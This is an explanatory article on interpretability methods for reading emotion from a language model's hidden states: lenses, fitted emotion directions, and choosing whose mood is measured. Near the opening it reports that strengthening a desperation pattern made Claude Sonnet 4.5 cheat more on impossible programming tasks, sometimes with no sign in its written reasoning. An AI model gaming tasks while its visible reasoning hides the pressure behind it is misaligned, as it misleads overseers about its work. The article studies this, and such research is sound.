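# Reading mood and emotion from a language model's hidden states: how a learned readout is fitted and validated

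## What it means to read an emotion from a model's hidden states

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms those numbers many times, and uses the final result to predict the next piece of text. Some of the intermediate numbers carry information about emotion, such as whether a passage is cheerful, whether a character is afraid, or what tone the coming reply will take. A *readout* is a fixed rule that turns these numbers into named scores, for example 0.3 for "afraid" and −0.1 for "calm" at one word.

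Researchers want such scores because a model's wording may not reflect what is happening inside it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that when researchers artificially strengthened the internal pattern associated with desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models, it cheated more often on programming tasks with impossible requirements. In some cases, its written reasoning showed no emotional markers.

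### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*: words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, an ordered list of usually several thousand numbers. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Today's large language models are *transformers*, which pass the vector through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest comes from processing within the position.

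A *hidden state* is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. A 500-token text in a 40-layer model produces 20,000 hidden states, and anyone measuring an emotion has to choose which ones to use.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's raw score, or *logit*, the model multiplies that token's row by the rescaled vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

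### Why a concept can correspond to a direction

A *direction*, meaning a particular weighted combination of all the numbers in the vector, works better for reading fear than a single artificial neuron. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, explains that looking for a single neuron usually fails because a concept tends to spread over many numbers and one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations.

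The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a model represents a concept, such as fear, as a direction in its hidden states. The architecture makes this plausible. Each layer adds vectors to a shared stream, and later layers extract information from the stream largely by multiplying it by matrices. If the model adds roughly the same vector whenever fear is relevant, a later layer can detect this with one multiplication.

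A *projection* measures how far a hidden state points along a direction. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the direction for "afraid" were (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of the hidden state (2, 1) would be the dot product, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which doesn't depend on those lengths and always lies between −1 and 1.

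| Hidden state | Length | Dot product with "afraid" | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2) | 4.47 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| (4, −3) | 5.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| (−1, −0.5) | 1.12 | −1.0 | −0.89 |

Doubling the hidden state doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine. The state (4, −3) is the longest in the table but scores zero because it is perpendicular to the "afraid" direction. Whether a negative score means "calm" depends on what the fearful text was compared with when the direction was computed.

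Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates positive from negative text in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. They fitted it with five methods. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with at most about 0.02 with a random direction. A direction fitted to a few dozen English adjectives also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

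Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, found that sentiment directions transfer well between kinds of text, but that the assumption of linearity is only approximately true. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) is motivated by a similar concern that one shared direction may miss variation in how a text uses sentiment.

### Valence and arousal

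Psychologists commonly place an emotion on two axes, *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and *arousal* (how intense or activated it is). Excitement is high in arousal and contentment is low, though both are pleasant. Terror is likewise higher in arousal than gloom, though both are unpleasant.

Axes close to these also appear inside a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) fitted one direction for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found the axes along which those directions differ most. The largest axis accounted for 26% of the variation and the next for 15%. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the largest axis correlated with the valence ratings at r = 0.81, and positions on the next with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66 (1 would be a perfect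 correlation).

This result is reassuring but modest. The team expected a simple text-embedding model to show a similar structure, and treated the match as a sanity check. The two axes together cover 41% of the variation among the 171 directions, so summarizing mood in two numbers discards more than half of it. Fear and anger, for instance, are both unpleasant and intense, so the two numbers may not distinguish them well.

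### The logit lens

The *logit lens* gets words out of a hidden state without fitting anything. It takes the hidden state h from an intermediate layer, rescales it as the model would after its last layer, and applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model already uses to turn its final hidden state into token scores. The result, softmax(W_U · norm(h)), gives the next-token probabilities the model would have produced if the remaining layers had contributed nothing.

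*J-Space* gives an example using Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, starting at layer 15, the logit lens returned candidates such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29. But the model already represented the idea of a spider at layers 22 to 24, where a corrected lens, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, ranked "spider" first.

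The logit lens can fail at middle layers because training fits the unembedding matrix to final-layer vectors, and the layers in between can change how the residual stream encodes a concept. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the unembedding row for "afraid" is (1, 0) and the later layers rotate every vector a quarter turn clockwise, so that (0, 3) becomes (3, 0). A middle-layer state of (0, 3) will then produce an "afraid" score of 3 at the final layer, but the logit lens multiplies the unrotated state by (1, 0) and gets zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this kind of change representational drift, and reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

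Correcting for drift doesn't always help, because in early layers the model may not have computed the concept yet, and then no change of coordinates will find it. Even the J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced it. The same paper reports that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, but less reliably in the earlier layers. The logit lens may well be good enough for late layers.

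### Two families of readout

Some readouts start from emotion labels. Researchers record the hidden states for text whose emotion they know, then compute a direction that separates, for example, fearful passages from the others. The score is the projection onto that direction. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, compares the resulting patterns to rulers. The simplest versions need only labelled text and access to the hidden states.

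The labels also limit what a readout can measure. A set of 171 directions has no direction for a state that nobody put on the list. If the stories labeled fearful also tend to take place at night, the fear direction may partly measure darkness. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, warns in a teaching chapter that the results of classifiers trained on hidden states may not reflect how the model itself works on its original task.

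The other family starts without emotion labels. The J-lens multiplies a hidden state by a matrix that represents the average effect of its layer on the final layer, then applies the unembedding matrix. To estimate the first matrix, researchers run ordinary unlabelled text through the model and compute *gradients*, which measure how a small change at one layer would alter the final one. This requires access to the model's weights, and the lens is specific to one saved version of one model, as *U-Space* (2026) points out.

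The lens produces a ranked list of words. A researcher then scores those words against a *lexicon*, a predetermined list of words that count towards, say, fear. This method still relies on human judgement about what counts as fear, but applies it only after the lens has produced the words.

A J-lens can miss an emotion that a labelled direction might detect. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit into a single token. It can also miss information that the model is using but is not poised to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude was asked to predict the next word of a past-tense passage, it kept to the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When Claude was instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear over the same passage. The experiment did not involve emotions, but by analogy,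 a model could adjust its reply to a frightened user without any fear word appearing in the lens.

The two families may capture largely different parts of how a model represents a concept. In tests of the J-lens, researchers computed directions for a range of ordinary concepts from contrasting prompts and measured how much of each direction a handful of J-lens word directions could reproduce. The median was 6 to 7% of the direction's variance. When the model had to report something, swapping this small part for another concept's brought the new answer into the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. If emotion directions behave the same way, a labelled direction and a lens could give different readings of a passage even if both work correctly.

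Researchers can check fitted emotion directions and vocabulary lenses against each other. Sofroniew and colleagues passed their emotion directions through the logit lens, and the one for "desperate" gave high scores to tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The J-lens provides a vector in the residual stream for every word in its vocabulary, so researchers can also project hidden states onto the vector for "afraid", just as they would onto a fitted direction.

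### How the methods developed

The logit lens came first, in an anonymous 2020 blog post. Tigges and colleagues circulated their work on sentiment in October 2023, and it was published as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger, 2024). On 2 April 2026, Anthropic extended the approach from one positive–negative axis in small models to 171 emotion concepts in a commercial one. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) followed in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, published on 6 July 2026. That paper was about reasoning and verbal report in general, and emotion was a side finding. In safety tests, the lens showed words like "panic" when the model's output contained nothing of the kind. Work to validate the J-lens for measuring mood is therefore only months old.

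### Four things "the model represents fear" can mean

In the weakest sense, reading fear from hidden states means that fear is *decodable*, so some rule applied to those states picks out fearful text better than chance. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) provides only this kind of evidence. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of LLaMA models detected sentiment best in the middle layers, with accuracy up to 14% above that of prompting. But a hidden state is a vector of several thousand numbers, and a classifier can exploit information in it that the model may never use.

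A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the information, and testing it requires an intervention. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from the residual stream while a model classified film reviews. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, so the model was using the direction in that task.

A fear reading may not belong to the *Assistant*, the character whose lines developers train a chat model to write, because the model also represents the user and anyone else in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. In one prompt, a user claims to feel great after taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. The "terrified" reading in late layers was higher when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, even on the user's own cheerful words. The user expresses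 no terror there, and the Assistant has not yet spoken; the researchers interpret the reading as an assessment of the situation. They also searched for a representation of one character's lasting emotional state. Their best candidate classified test dialogues well above chance, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion.

A model can use an emotion pattern in its hidden states without treating the emotion as its own. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached a pleasant or unpleasant activation pattern to one of two meaningless "zones" while keeping every visible word identical, then let the model choose a zone. The hidden pattern robustly shifted the choice in five of seven open models. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it carried over to predictions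 about a third person who had been to neither zone. The pattern acted much more like a property of the place than a memory of how the Assistant had fared there.

The last meaning is that the model *feels* fear. Readouts and interventions can provide evidence about decoding, use and ownership, but not about feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings do not imply subjective experience, and Berg and Kaiser leave the question open even though they show effects on choice. *J-Space* explains that an intervention on hidden states shows what a representation does, but inferring experience from that requires a philosophical premise that the experiment cannot provide.

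## Deciding whose emotion to measure, and over how much text

Suppose a user tells a chat model that her boss fired her this morning, and the model begins a sympathetic reply. If a readout shows "sad" at some token, it could reflect the tone of the words there, the user's distress, the feelings of someone she mentions, or the tone of the Assistant's next words. These are easy to confuse because they often coincide. A researcher who wants to measure one of them has to choose data for the fit and token positions that separate it from the others.

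The model receives a conversation as one text, with labels such as "Human" and "Assistant" marking whose turn it is (many open models use special tokens instead). A readout can run over the user's tokens as well as the Assistant's.

### The user's emotion and the coming reply

A sad message tends to get a sad-sounding answer, so ordinary emotional prompts can't show whether a readout follows the user's emotion or the reply's. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's. One user has put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's tip. Another has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they're nothing, and a third complains that Claude's last response was a waste of time. They compared readings at the full stop ending the user's statement with readings at the colon after "Assistant",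 the last token before the reply.

The two sets of readings correlated only weakly (r = 0.11). The "loving" reading rose at the colon on every prompt, whatever the user had expressed. Excitement could carry over from the user to the Assistant, but when the user was critical, the readings shifted to calm.

The team then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with this average at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the full stop. Squaring the correlations shows that the colon readings account for about 76% of the variation in the average, and the full-stop readings for about 35%. The colon reading is therefore a good predictor of the reply's opening tone, and it is available before the model starts writing.

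The reading at the colon predicts only a short stretch of the response, though. Twenty tokens cover little more than the first sentence, which is often a sympathetic one before the practical advice. Eight prompts is also a small sample, and other models may not separate the two positions so cleanly. In a partial replication on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, the correlation between the user's and the Assistant's positions was 0.63. Anyone using the colon to measure the Assistant's tone should repeat the comparison on the model they are studying.

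### Speakers and characters

An emotion measured only on the Assistant's tokens may still not be the Assistant's own. When a user asked Claude for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, the "guilt" direction was active throughout the monologue. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the highest emotion readings in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a training stage in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at tasks. Most came from passages where the task called for an emotional tone, such as role-play, or where the prompt contained emotional material.

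To see how the model handles several people at once, the team wrote 16 short scenarios in which two people are in different emotional states, each followed by a statement that mentions both again. At the emotion words, the matching directions were active from the early layers on. At a later word such as "her", referring to a calm friend, the "calm" reading started low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model apparently retrieves a character's emotion when that character comes up again. For a study of one character's mood, the useful tokens are therefore those that refer to that character, since an average over the whole passage would mix the emotions of everyone in it.

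Dialogue also raises the question of whether the model has a special set of directions for the Assistant. The team generated conversations between a human and an AI and gave each side a random emotion, so an excited human might be talking to a melancholy assistant. Because the two emotions were independent, the team could fit separate directions for each speaker's emotion on the human's tokens and on the Assistant's tokens.

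The directions fell into two groups, one for the present speaker's emotion and one for the other speaker's. The direction for the human's emotion on the human's tokens, for example, looked much like the direction for the Assistant's emotion on the Assistant's tokens. For the same emotion, the present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly perpendicular. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern, and the team found no significant evidence of directions specific to the Assistant.

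Directions fitted to labelled stories, the most common kind, resemble the present-speaker group much more than the other-speaker group. On a set of emotional test texts, story-fitted and present-speaker readings agreed fairly well (a mean r² of 0.66 across emotions), though agreement was much weaker for "calm" and "loving". A story-fitted "afraid" direction is therefore poorly suited to monitoring the user's fear from the Assistant's tokens. Running it over the user's own tokens would work better, as would using an other-speaker direction.

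An other-speaker direction also seems to contain the present speaker's reaction. When the team added the "other speaker is afraid" direction while Claude answered a plain greeting, Claude offered reassurance. When they added "other speaker is angry", it apologised. Among the present-speaker directions, the closest matches to "other speaker is angry" were "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). A high score for the user's anger may therefore partly reflect that Claude is preparing to apologise. The authors warn that some of these similarities could come from the generated dialogues, since the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair.

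### Whether a lasting mood exists to be read

In people, "mood" implies a lasting state. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Psychologists call this *emotional inertia*. *SCoPE* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions in conversation, reviews this research and reports that earlier emotional states predict later ones but fade towards a baseline. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, place an emotion between a reflex and a mood, since it outlasts a reflex but ends more clearly than a mood.

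A transformer has no obvious place to keep a persistent mood, because the residual stream starts afresh at each token. For a mood to persist in the hidden states, attention would have to bring the same emotional information to every position, even where it wasn't relevant.

Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues and stories in which a preamble describes how a character feels, then trained one classifier to predict that emotion, out of 15, from the hidden states on the character's own lines. They used five kinds of material, chosen so that detecting the emotion in the words would not be enough. They tested the classifier on a held-out 10% of the data, where guessing would score 0.067.

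| What the character does | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 0.760 |
| Discusses another person's different emotion | 0.826 |

These numbers may not show a lasting state, because the preamble had already described the emotion and traces of it could reach the later lines through attention. That could explain why the classifier did far better than guessing even when the character was chatting about something neutral. Accuracy was still lowest for neutral topics, which is also suspicious. There, the team put an emotional preamble in front of existing neutral dialogues. For the other four kinds, a language model wrote the preamble and the character's lines together, and it may have left hints of the emotion in the wording.

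The authors distrusted the classifier because its readings on natural documents were very low overall, and even the passages it scored highest showed little emotion. If it had learned a general sign of a person's emotional state, those passages should have been about people in such states. The authors suspect it *overfitted*, meaning that it learned quirks of the generated material.

This failure doesn't rule out a lasting state. The model might represent one in a nonlinear form that a linear classifier would miss. Or it might store the information in its *keys and values*, the vectors that attention uses to read from earlier positions, and retrieve it only when needed.

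The team also looked for hidden emotions by fitting directions to dialogues in which a character feels one of 15 emotions but displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairs. The direction fitted to hidden anger was most active where people say things like "I am not angry" in situations that might well anger them, and adding such directions to the residual stream typically made characters deny the emotion. The directions therefore seem to track the denial of an emotion rather than the hidden emotion itself, and the team calls them *emotion deflection* directions.

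In Claude's own replies, the anger-deflection direction gave high readings when users insulted Claude and it answered calmly, but not when users described an injustice and it reacted openly. The direction also responded to some strongly positive prompts, and the authors can't explain why. A researcher who fits a direction to concealed feelings to find the Assistant's true mood could end up measuring concealment instead.

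### How long a tone stays detectable

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, report a seemingly opposite result, that a user's emotional tone remains detectable for hundreds of tokens. They assembled about 400,000 English utterances, starting with 300,000 Reddit comments. A language model, Qwen3-32B, sorted the comments into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. It also rewrote some neutral comments to express an emotion and wrote about 60,000 new posts.

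Zhang and Zhong then trained small two-layer neural networks to recover these labels from the hidden states of other models. Using the final layer's hidden state at the end of the input, the networks matched the label 79% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 77% for LLaMA 3.2-3B, compared with 14% for guessing.

For the persistence test, those two models wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. Zhang and Zhong trained a new classifier to predict the emotion of the user's original message from one hidden state at a random position in the reply, along with that position's distance from the start. They measured its accuracy up to token 400. The signal weakened with distance, but at different rates for different emotions. Anger and fear stayed detectable longest. Joy, surprise and disgust faded quickly, even though the classifiers could barely tell disgust from anger.

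A classifier can detect the user's emotion at token 400 even if the model maintains no emotional state, because the user's message is still in the context and available to attention. The reply's wording can also reveal the emotion. An answer to a frightened user may spend several paragraphs on safety precautions, and a classifier trained to infer the user's emotion from the reply can learn that such precautions usually follow fear. Zhang and Zhong suggest that anger and fear last because the assistant keeps up a calming, explanatory or sympathetic tone, and they caution that their curves show only a detectable signal.

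They also found that, with no system prompt, Qwen3-32B judged only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry messages to be angry, and 16% of LLaMA's. If the replies in the persistence test were similar, the classifier was mostly recovering the user's anger from text that wasn't angry. A label such as "anger, token 300" would then describe the message the model is answering, and would be little evidence of the answer's tone.

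The labels are also a weakness, because they came from a language model, not people. In one of the paper's examples, the user writes "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" and the label is "sadness". Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that using Qwen models both to build the data and to evaluate the results may have introduced some bias.

A stricter test keeps the later words the same and changes only the earlier ones. Sofroniew and colleagues did this on a small scale with a user who says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then adds an identical sentence about an anniversary party. In the late layers, the "happy" reading stayed slightly higher throughout that sentence in the "really good" version, and the gap was much clearer at the colon before the reply. Since the words at those tokens are the same, the difference must come from the earlier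 context. But the test spans only one sentence, and the marriage is plainly relevant to advice about the party. Adding an unrelated topic in between would be a harder test of whether a mood lasts.

The evidence from multi-turn conversations is mixed. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models. They fitted directions for happy versus sad, interested versus bored, focused versus distracted, and impulsive versus planning, using replies in which a system prompt told the model to adopt one side of a pair. The directions are therefore meant to measure the Assistant's own manner. Readings at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50.

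That is some continuity, although each conversation had a single topic, which could make neighbouring readings similar without any mood. The reading at a single token also depended heavily on the latest message. Martorell and Bianchi replaced the user's next message with a request to rate the model's state from 0 to 9. The reading at the start of the answer correlated at just 0.12 with the reading after the original message, and differed from it by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, which doesn't mention feelings, shifted the reading by the same amount. Part of the shift may come from preparing to output a single digit.

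When averaged over whole replies, the readings changed more slowly. Between the first and tenth turns, happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations on average, while impulsivity rose by 0.64. This drift is closer to what people usually mean by a change of mood. It also means that a late reply can differ from an early one just because the conversation has gone on longer.

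Researchers disagree about whether it matters that a model repeatedly looks up an emotion instead of keeping it active. Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion reorganises processing for a while, as when fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions. They see no such sustained shift in Anthropic's results and conclude that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts but doesn't have functional emotions. However, they ran no new measurements. Attention in a transformer depends on context, so researchers could test whether emotion patterns change what a model attends to. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that their directions don't show a persistent state, but they doubt that persistence is the right requirement for a system that can recall earlier text when needed.

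### What "mood" can mean in a study

A study can sidestep much of this dispute by defining mood according to what it measures.

| Target | Suitable fitting data | Tokens to read | What "mood" then means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text | Passages labelled by emotion | The whole passage | The average emotional tone of the writing |
| The user | Dialogues that vary each speaker's emotion independently | The user's tokens, or the Assistant's tokens with an other-speaker direction | The model's estimate of how the user feels |
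| A story character | Passages with several people in different states | Words that refer to the character | The emotion the model retrieves for that character |
| The coming reply | Dialogues that vary each speaker's emotion independently | The colon after "Assistant", or its equivalent | The tone prepared for the reply's opening |
| The Assistant over time | The same dialogues, plus test conversations with identical later turns after different earlier events | The Assistant's tokens over several turns | An emotion pattern that recurs from turn to turn |

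The definition for the Assistant's emotion over time is deliberately weak. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that consistent emotional behaviour across a conversation may come from the model activating similar emotion concepts anew at each step. Researchers can use a readout to establish that a concept recurs, for example by checking whether "sad" returns after an unrelated, cheerful exchange. Recurrence doesn't show that anything persisted in between, and no experiment described here has shown that it did.

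The right window length also depends on the question. In one of Anthropic's test transcripts, a user asked for features to keep young, lower-income players engaged with a mobile game built on chance. The "anger" reading was high while Claude reasoned about the harm, somewhat lower during its refusal, and much lower when it asked whether it could help with something else. Averaging over the whole turn would give a moderate reading. It would be better to use only the reasoning when studying how Claude reacts to harmful requests, while a study of how Claude comes across to users should start at the refusal.

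## Fitting emotion directions from labelled text

The simplest way to fit an emotion direction is to average a model's hidden states over texts that convey the emotion, then subtract the average over texts that convey other emotions. The result is a *difference of means*. Sofroniew and colleagues fitted their 171 directions this way, and other researchers have since used the same method on open models. The texts need the most care, because any consistent difference between the two sets ends up in the direction, whether or not it concerns emotion.

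### Writing the stories

The team started with 171 emotion words, including some that many people wouldn't call emotions, such as "sleepy" and "stubborn". They also used 100 one-line topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence" and "A tenant receives an eviction notice". For each combination of topic and emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

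Because every emotion has the same 100 topics, the topics should cancel. Suppose the average hidden state of a story is roughly the sum of a part common to all stories (a), a part for its topic (b), a part for its emotion (c) and some noise. Averaging over 1,200 stories removes most of the noise, and the average topic part is the same for every emotion. Subtracting the overall average from the average for one emotion then gives

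(a + mean b + c) − (a + mean b + mean c) = c − mean c

and only the emotion part is left.

The cancellation is imperfect because each story's plot has to make its emotion plausible. In one "happy" story about a felled childhood tree, the tree made way for a children's hospital. If happy stories often need a twist like this and sad ones don't, the "happy" direction may partly measure plot twists.

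The prompt required Claude to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. Otherwise the "afraid" direction might just detect the word "afraid". Claude didn't always follow the rule. In one of the published "happy" stories, a character gives a laugh that is "surprised and delighted", and "delighted" is one of the 171 emotion words. The stories also repeat some stock gestures across emotions. Characters wipe their hands on their jeans in two of the five published "nervous" stories, a "desperate" one and a "guilty" one, so these directions may share a component for fidgeting.

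### From hidden states to directions

Next, the team ran the model over the stories and recorded the residual stream at every layer. For one layer, let h(t) be the hidden state at token t of a story with T tokens. The story's average is

s = [h(50) + h(51) + … + h(T)] / (T − 49)

The average starts at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then, whereas an opening sentence may describe only an event, such as a package arriving. Averaging over the remaining tokens keeps any single word from dominating.

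Let μ_e be the average of s over the 1,200 stories for emotion e, and μ the average of all 171 values of μ_e. The raw direction is

v_e = μ_e − μ

Subtracting μ removes what all the stories have in common, such as being English prose by the same author. It also makes every direction relative to the list of emotions, so a score of zero for "sad" means about as sad as the average emotional story rather than emotionally neutral. The 171 words include more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones, so μ probably lies somewhat on the unpleasant side.

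Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could still move the readings. To reduce this, they generated dialogues in which a person asks an AI about code, facts or practical tasks and neither expresses any feeling. They then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA) to the hidden states for these dialogues. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. The team took the top components, u_1 to u_k, with k just large enough to explain 50% of the variance, and subtracted the part of each emotion direction that lay along them:

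d_e = v_e − (v_e · u_1) u_1 − … − (v_e · u_k) u_k

The reasoning is that if hidden states vary a lot along a direction even in emotionless text, movement along that direction is poor evidence of emotion. This step removed some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but the team's qualitative findings were the same without it.

One way to score a new hidden state h is to centre it and project it onto the cleaned direction, scaled to length 1:

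score_e(h) = (h − μ) · d_e / |d_e|

The team often reported cosines instead. Centring shifts all the scores for one emotion by the same amount, so it can change whether "afraid" or "sad" scores higher at a given token, but not which token has the highest "afraid" score. The team did all this at every layer, but took most of their results from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

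### A worked example

In an invented example, a model has three numbers in its residual stream, and directions are fitted for three emotions. The single neutral component is (0, 0, 1), and the average of the three emotion means is (0, 1, 3).

| Emotion | Mean hidden state | Minus the overall mean | Neutral component removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 0, −1) | (4, 0, 0) |
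| Sad | (−1, −2, 2) | (−1, −3, −1) | (−1, −3, 0) |
| Afraid | (−3, 4, 5) | (−3, 3, 2) | (−3, 3, 0) |

Now suppose the model produces the hidden state (−2, 5, 4) on a new text. Subtracting the overall mean gives (−2, 4, 1). The scores are:

- Happy: (−2 × 4) / 4 = −2.0
- Sad: (−2 × −1 + 4 × −3) / √10 = −10 / 3.16 = −3.2
- Afraid: (−2 × −3 + 4 × 3) / √18 = 18 / 4.24 = 4.2

The text scores as fearful. The raw directions give almost the same scores here (−2.2, −3.3 and 4.3), but they fail on a state such as (0, 1, 9), which differs from the overall mean only along the neutral component. The raw "afraid" direction scores that state 2.6, while the cleaned one scores it zero.

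The directions also depend on which emotions are in the comparison set. Without the happy stories, the overall mean would be (−2, 1, 3.5), and the cleaned directions for "afraid" and "sad" would be (−1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0). These are exact opposites, so the readout could no longer register a text as both sad and afraid.

### When removing a neutral component deletes emotion

Removing the neutral component reduced the squared length of the "happy" direction by 6%, "sad" by 9% and "afraid" by 18%. This is an improvement if the third coordinate reflects something like formality, but if it reflects physical agitation, the step has deleted part of what distinguishes fear. For example, if "panicked" stories averaged (−3, 4, 8), which differs from "afraid" only in the third coordinate, the "panicked" and "afraid" directions would be identical after this step.

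This can happen whenever the neutral transcripts vary in a quality that is also part of an emotion. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) point out in *Emotions Where Art Thou* that neutral language is itself an emotional register, so an emotionless baseline is impossible. Even in dry technical transcripts, some answers will sound more certain than others, and some requests will be more urgent. Certainty may share a direction with "self-confident", and urgency with "desperate". The 50% threshold doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on how much the hidden states vary, not on what the variation means.

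Cleaning can also leave confounds in place. Dialogues about code and geography hardly vary in how dark the setting is, so an "afraid" direction that partly measures darkness will still do so afterwards.

A researcher can check for both problems by comparing the raw and cleaned directions on text from another source. If cleaning greatly shortens a direction and makes it less accurate at detecting its emotion, the neutral set probably wasn't neutral for that emotion.

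### Other ways to fit a direction

**Contrasting system prompts.** The researcher asks the model the same questions under two opposing instructions, for example to be cheerful and to be gloomy, and subtracts one average hidden state from the other. Martorell and Bianchi fitted their directions for the Assistant's manner this way. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work that used directions from prompts as short as "Love" and "Hate" to shift models' behaviour. Because the questions are identical, their topics cancel out in the subtraction, without the need for 205,200 stories. The hidden states also come from the Assistant's own replies.

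The instruction stays in the context, where the model can still attend to it, so the direction may encode having been told to sound cheerful more than sounding cheerful. One remedy is to save the replies and run the model over them again without the instruction. A pair of prompts also gives only one axis, which cannot distinguish a lack of cheerfulness from gloom.

Human-labelled datasets such as GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, contain language that people actually use, but their topics aren't balanced across emotions. If the angry comments are mostly about politics and the grateful ones mostly about advice, a difference of means will include the difference in topic as well. The texts can also be very short. According to Reichman and colleagues, GoEmotions comments average one or two sentences of about nine words, so most are too short for a method that starts at the 50th token.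 I would rather use such data for testing than for fitting.

**Logistic regression** trains a classifier to predict the label and uses its weights as the direction. Unlike a difference of means, it favours whatever separates the classes most reliably. Suppose fearful and calm texts differ on average by 2 in one hidden-state number with variance 4, and by 1 in another with variance 0.25. The difference of means is (2, 1). For independent, bell-shaped data, an ideal linear classifier divides each difference by that number's variance and gets (0.5, 4), so it relies mainly on the second number.

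That improves accuracy if the second number reflects fear, but not if it reflects a quirk of the generated stories. Such a quirk may have caused the problems with the classifier that Sofroniew and colleagues trained to find lasting emotional states. Logistic regression is a better choice when the text to be classified is much like the training data, or when the training data come from several independent sources.

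Singular value decomposition (SVD), applied to centred data, finds the same axes as PCA. It doesn't use the labels, so it can reveal the main ways emotions differ without a researcher choosing them. However, it finds the directions along which the data vary most, and these reflect emotion only if the texts differ in little else. A researcher also has to name each axis by looking at where the emotions fall on it.

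The choice of fitting method may matter less than the choice of text. Tigges and colleagues fitted a sentiment direction with five methods and got broadly similar directions. A difference of means is a sensible default for measurement because it has nothing to tune and a researcher can trace each direction to two averages.

### Emotion axes from rewritten sentences

To suit SVD, Reichman and colleagues used a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion would be the main systematic difference between the texts. They averaged each text's hidden states over all tokens, stacked and centred these averages, and applied SVD. For some later tests, they kept 50 dimensions as an "emotional subspace". They did this for five models with about 8 billion parameters each: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and Ministral.

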